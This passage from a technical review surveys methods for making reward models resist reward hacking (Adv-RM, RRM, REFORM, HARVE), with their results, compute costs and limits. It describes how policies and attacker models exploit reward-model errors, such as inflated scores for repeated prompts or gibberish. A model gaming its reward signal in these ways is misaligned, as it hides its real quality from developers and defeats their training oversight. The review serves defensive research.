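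In the artificial setting, where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept most of their gains as training continued. Their highest gold reward was only slightly better than with ordinary training. In the more realistic setting, with three judges, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The reward model's score on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0.

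A developer who could stop ordinary training at exactly the right moment would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. But developers can't see the gold reward, so they have to guess when to stop, and a repaired reward model reduces the harm from stopping too late.

Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the computation, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. An ordinary run uses 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model.

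Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacker's responses because they are too similar. This fits their finding that the attacker tended to settle on one weakness in each target, such as a high score for repeating the prompt. A thousand examples are probably enough to teach a reward model that repeating the prompt is bad, and further examples crowd out ordinary preferences. More rounds would supply different failures, but the policy improved very little after the second.

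Two rounds can also leave errors that the attacker's two reward models share, since Adv-RM can't find those.

### Adding answers to other questions

An easier source of rejected responses is the preference dataset itself. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) pair the original responses with responses to other prompts. They divide the reasons for a preference into how well a response serves the prompt and everything that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary pairs can't always separate the two.

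For each prompt, the method collects the two original responses and four from two randomly selected other prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight contain one response to the prompt and one to another prompt. The response to the prompt becomes the chosen one.
- Six contain two responses to other prompts. The method labels these as ties.

The ties weaken the influence of style. Suppose bold text wins 80 of 100 pairs in which only one response uses it. A reward model with no other information learns a bonus of $\log(80/20) \approx 1.39$ for bold text. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, adding 100 ties between a bold and a plain response lowers the bonus to $\log(130/70) \approx 0.62$. Adding 600 instead lowers it to 0.17. The same happens to any feature unrelated to the prompt, so nobody has to know in advance that bold text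 is the problem.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that this data completely removes the influence of such features. But a flexible network could also fit the data by giving no weight to bold text when both responses are off-topic and still rewarding it when both are relevant. The original pairs, in which bold text usually wins, remain in the training data and would support that rule.

The method also assumes that a rejected response is still better than a random answer to another question. This is reasonable when the rejected response is a mediocre summary, but doubtful when it gives dangerous instructions. Many people would then prefer the irrelevant answer, but the method would label the dangerous one as chosen.

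The researchers tested the idea on a model built from Gemma-2-9b-it that reads two responses together and picks one. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. They then trained one policy with the original model and another with the repaired model, using DPO for both. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model marks out of 10, the policy from the original model scored 7.27 and the policy from the repaired model scored 8.31. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, were 33.46% and 52.49%.

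These policy gains are much larger than those in Tamber and colleagues' experiment, but a policy trained with DPO can't search for the repaired model's errors. Bukharin and colleagues ran a harder test, using the same augmentation in reinforcement learning. They found it a strong competitor to Adv-RM, though training was still much more stable with Adv-RM. They suggest combining the two.

Random answers are usually easy to reject, which limits their value as training examples. Once a reward model ranks such a pair correctly with a margin of 5, the gradient of the loss is only 0.007, so the ties probably provide most of the remaining training signal. Random answers also prepare the model poorly for near misses, such as RewardHackBench's answers to closely related questions.

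### Letting the reward model guide the search for its failures

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, which steers a language model one token at a time towards text that the reward model scores wrongly. The method needs neither a trained attacker nor a second reward model.

To find bad responses that score too highly, REFORM uses a policy $\pi^-$ trained on preference data with the labels flipped, so that its responses tend to be bad. At each position, it takes the policy's five most probable next tokens and selects

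$$\arg\max_{v}\;\big[\,r(x,\,y_{<i}\,v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x,\,y_{<i})\,\big],$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far. The first term favours tokens that raise the reward model's score, and the second keeps the text fluent. To find good responses that score too low, REFORM uses a policy trained on the correct labels and selects tokens that lower the score. Both searches score unfinished responses, although reward models learn from complete ones, so the guidance is only approximate.

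In one example, both responses in the original pair help the user plan a cyberattack. REFORM generates a new response that refuses, but with stray capitals and misspellings. The reward model scored this refusal at −1.2 and the original rejected response at 2.1. The repair turns such cases into training pairs with the refusal as the chosen response.

The researchers apply this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which their earlier work found influence the reward model most. That is about 2,100 pairs in one dataset of harmful and harmless conversations and 3,750 in another. They keep only the new responses that reverse the ranking, then train a new reward model on the original and additional data.

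For the main test, Llama 3 70B distorted the preferred responses in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. The researchers measured how much less often the preferred responses then won. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, a later version of the paper, reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% for reward models built from Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The repair made the reward model slightly less robust to capitalisation. With Mistral, accuracy on undistorted pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. On 512 test pairs, those drops amount to three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance.

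This test measures whether a good response still scores higher than the rejected one after someone has made it look worse. Optimisation mostly exploits the opposite error, where a bad response gets an inflated score, and REFORM was less successful at finding these errors. On rejected responses, it had no clear advantage over random changes or prompts based on known biases. It found more of these errors when it considered ten or more tokens at each position, but the text became less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five.

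They also tried to save computation by fine-tuning the existing reward model on the failures alone. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. A penalty for changing the model's hidden states raised it only to 52.32%. The original preferences have to stay in the training data, which may also explain why Adv-RM does worse when attacks make up too much of the data.

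With best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO, Gemini rated the policies' answers about as harmless with the repaired reward model as with the original, or slightly more so. The PPO runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether the repaired model would withstand longer training.

### Editing the scoring head

HARVE corrects a reward model without retraining it. The score is the product of the scoring head $w$ and the last hidden state $h$, so a change to $w$ changes every score in a predictable way. Liu, Bo and colleagues first select the three or four kinds of flawed legal answer in RewardHackBench on which a reward model does worst. For each pattern $k$, they take the training pairs $F_k$ in which the flawed response scored higher and calculate the average shift from the good response to the flawed one:

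$$\tilde v_k = \frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{i \in F_k}\big(h_i^{\text{flawed}} - h_i^{\text{good}}\big), \qquad v_k = \frac{\tilde v_k}{\lVert \tilde v_k\rVert}.$$

If $P$ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying along these directions, the new head is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

In two dimensions, suppose the head is $w = (1.0,\ 0.6)$ and the only direction to correct is $(0,\ 1)$. A flawed response differs from the good one by $(-0.5,\ 1.5)$, so it scores 0.4 higher than the good one. With $\alpha = 1$, the head becomes $(1.0,\ 0)$ and the flawed response scores 0.5 lower than the good one. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the head becomes $(1.0,\ -0.15)$ and the gap grows to 0.725.

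The paper reports that directions from fooled pairs align better with the scoring head than directions from all pairs (average cosine similarity 0.24 versus −0.05). Some of that difference is guaranteed, because the shift in every fooled pair must raise the score, so the average of those shifts must point partly along the head.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the good response scored higher, before and after the edit. The figures for the targeted and other patterns come from RewardHackBench's held-out pairs.

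| Reward model | α | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
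| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted patterns, though the results for the eight models average 24.0. Fine-tuning on the same flawed pairs mixed with general preference data helped much less. HARVE beat the better of two such mixtures by an average of 13.7 points and needed only a handful of examples of each pattern.

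The gains elsewhere are much smaller and less consistent. According to the paper's text, the other patterns improved for all eight reward models, but its results show a decline for three. Averages on RM-Bench also hide losses on particular subjects. The edit doubled GRM-Llama-3.2's score on hard chat questions from 31.8% to 64.3%, but its score on hard maths fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The smallest Skywork model lost seven points on code. The researchers chose $\alpha$ partly by its effect on RM-Bench, so those results are not an independent test.

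Every value of $\alpha$ in the table is above 1, so the edit penalises movement along the suspicious direction as well as removing the original reward for it. For RM-Mistral, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward. This works well on pairs in which the flawed response always lies further along that direction, but a policy could move the other way. If the direction represents confident writing without caveats, the edited head would reward unnecessary caveats, and training might produce answers that hedge everything. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't test edited reward models in best-of-$n$ selection or RLHF, where this problem would appear.

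The edit does more than remove a preference for polish. Removing each pattern's whole direction raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by 16.7 points on average. Removing only the direction that separates long, elaborate responses from short ones lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing only what remained of each pattern's direction without that component raised it by 5.3.

### Failures that the designers did not generate

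All these repairs share a limit, which is that the researchers tested them mainly on failures they knew how to generate.

| Method | Failures used for the repair | Main tests of the repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Combined training | Random changes, HotFlip swaps, inserted sentences, embedding shifts | The same text manipulations, masked-model swaps, RLHF |
| Adv-RM | Responses from its own attacker | The same attacker, RLHF |
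| RRM | Responses to other prompts | RewardBench, policies trained with DPO |
| REFORM | Responses steered by the reward model's scores | Four kinds of distortion, best-of-16, PPO, DPO |
| HARVE | Flawed legal answers | New pairs with the same flaws, other flaws, RM-Bench |

When a study did test a failure that training had not covered, the benefit was usually much smaller. Combined training cut the success of random changes by about 31 points and that of masked-model swaps by about two. HARVE raised accuracy by more than 20 points on the patterns it targeted and by about one on the others. REFORM is a partial exception. A different language model created the distortions in its test, but misspellings and odd capitals appear both in that test and in the responses REFORM generates for training.

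None of the five repair studies tested its reward model on the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. Training on random edits might help, since it trains a reward model to give lower scores to broken text, but a single broken word in a normal answer is very different from 2,048 tokens of fragments. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that no search through text can cover every failure, and suggest looking for guarantees in the space of hidden states instead.

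Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and use their Auditor during RLHF to lower the reward for responses that look like exploits. But the Auditor, too, learns only from the exploits that the Hacker finds.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these tests because the policy finds failures that nobody selected in advance. It also shows the smallest measured benefits. Tamber and colleagues found a small lead over ordinary training, and Bukharin and colleagues found that training stayed useful for longer but reached almost the same peak.
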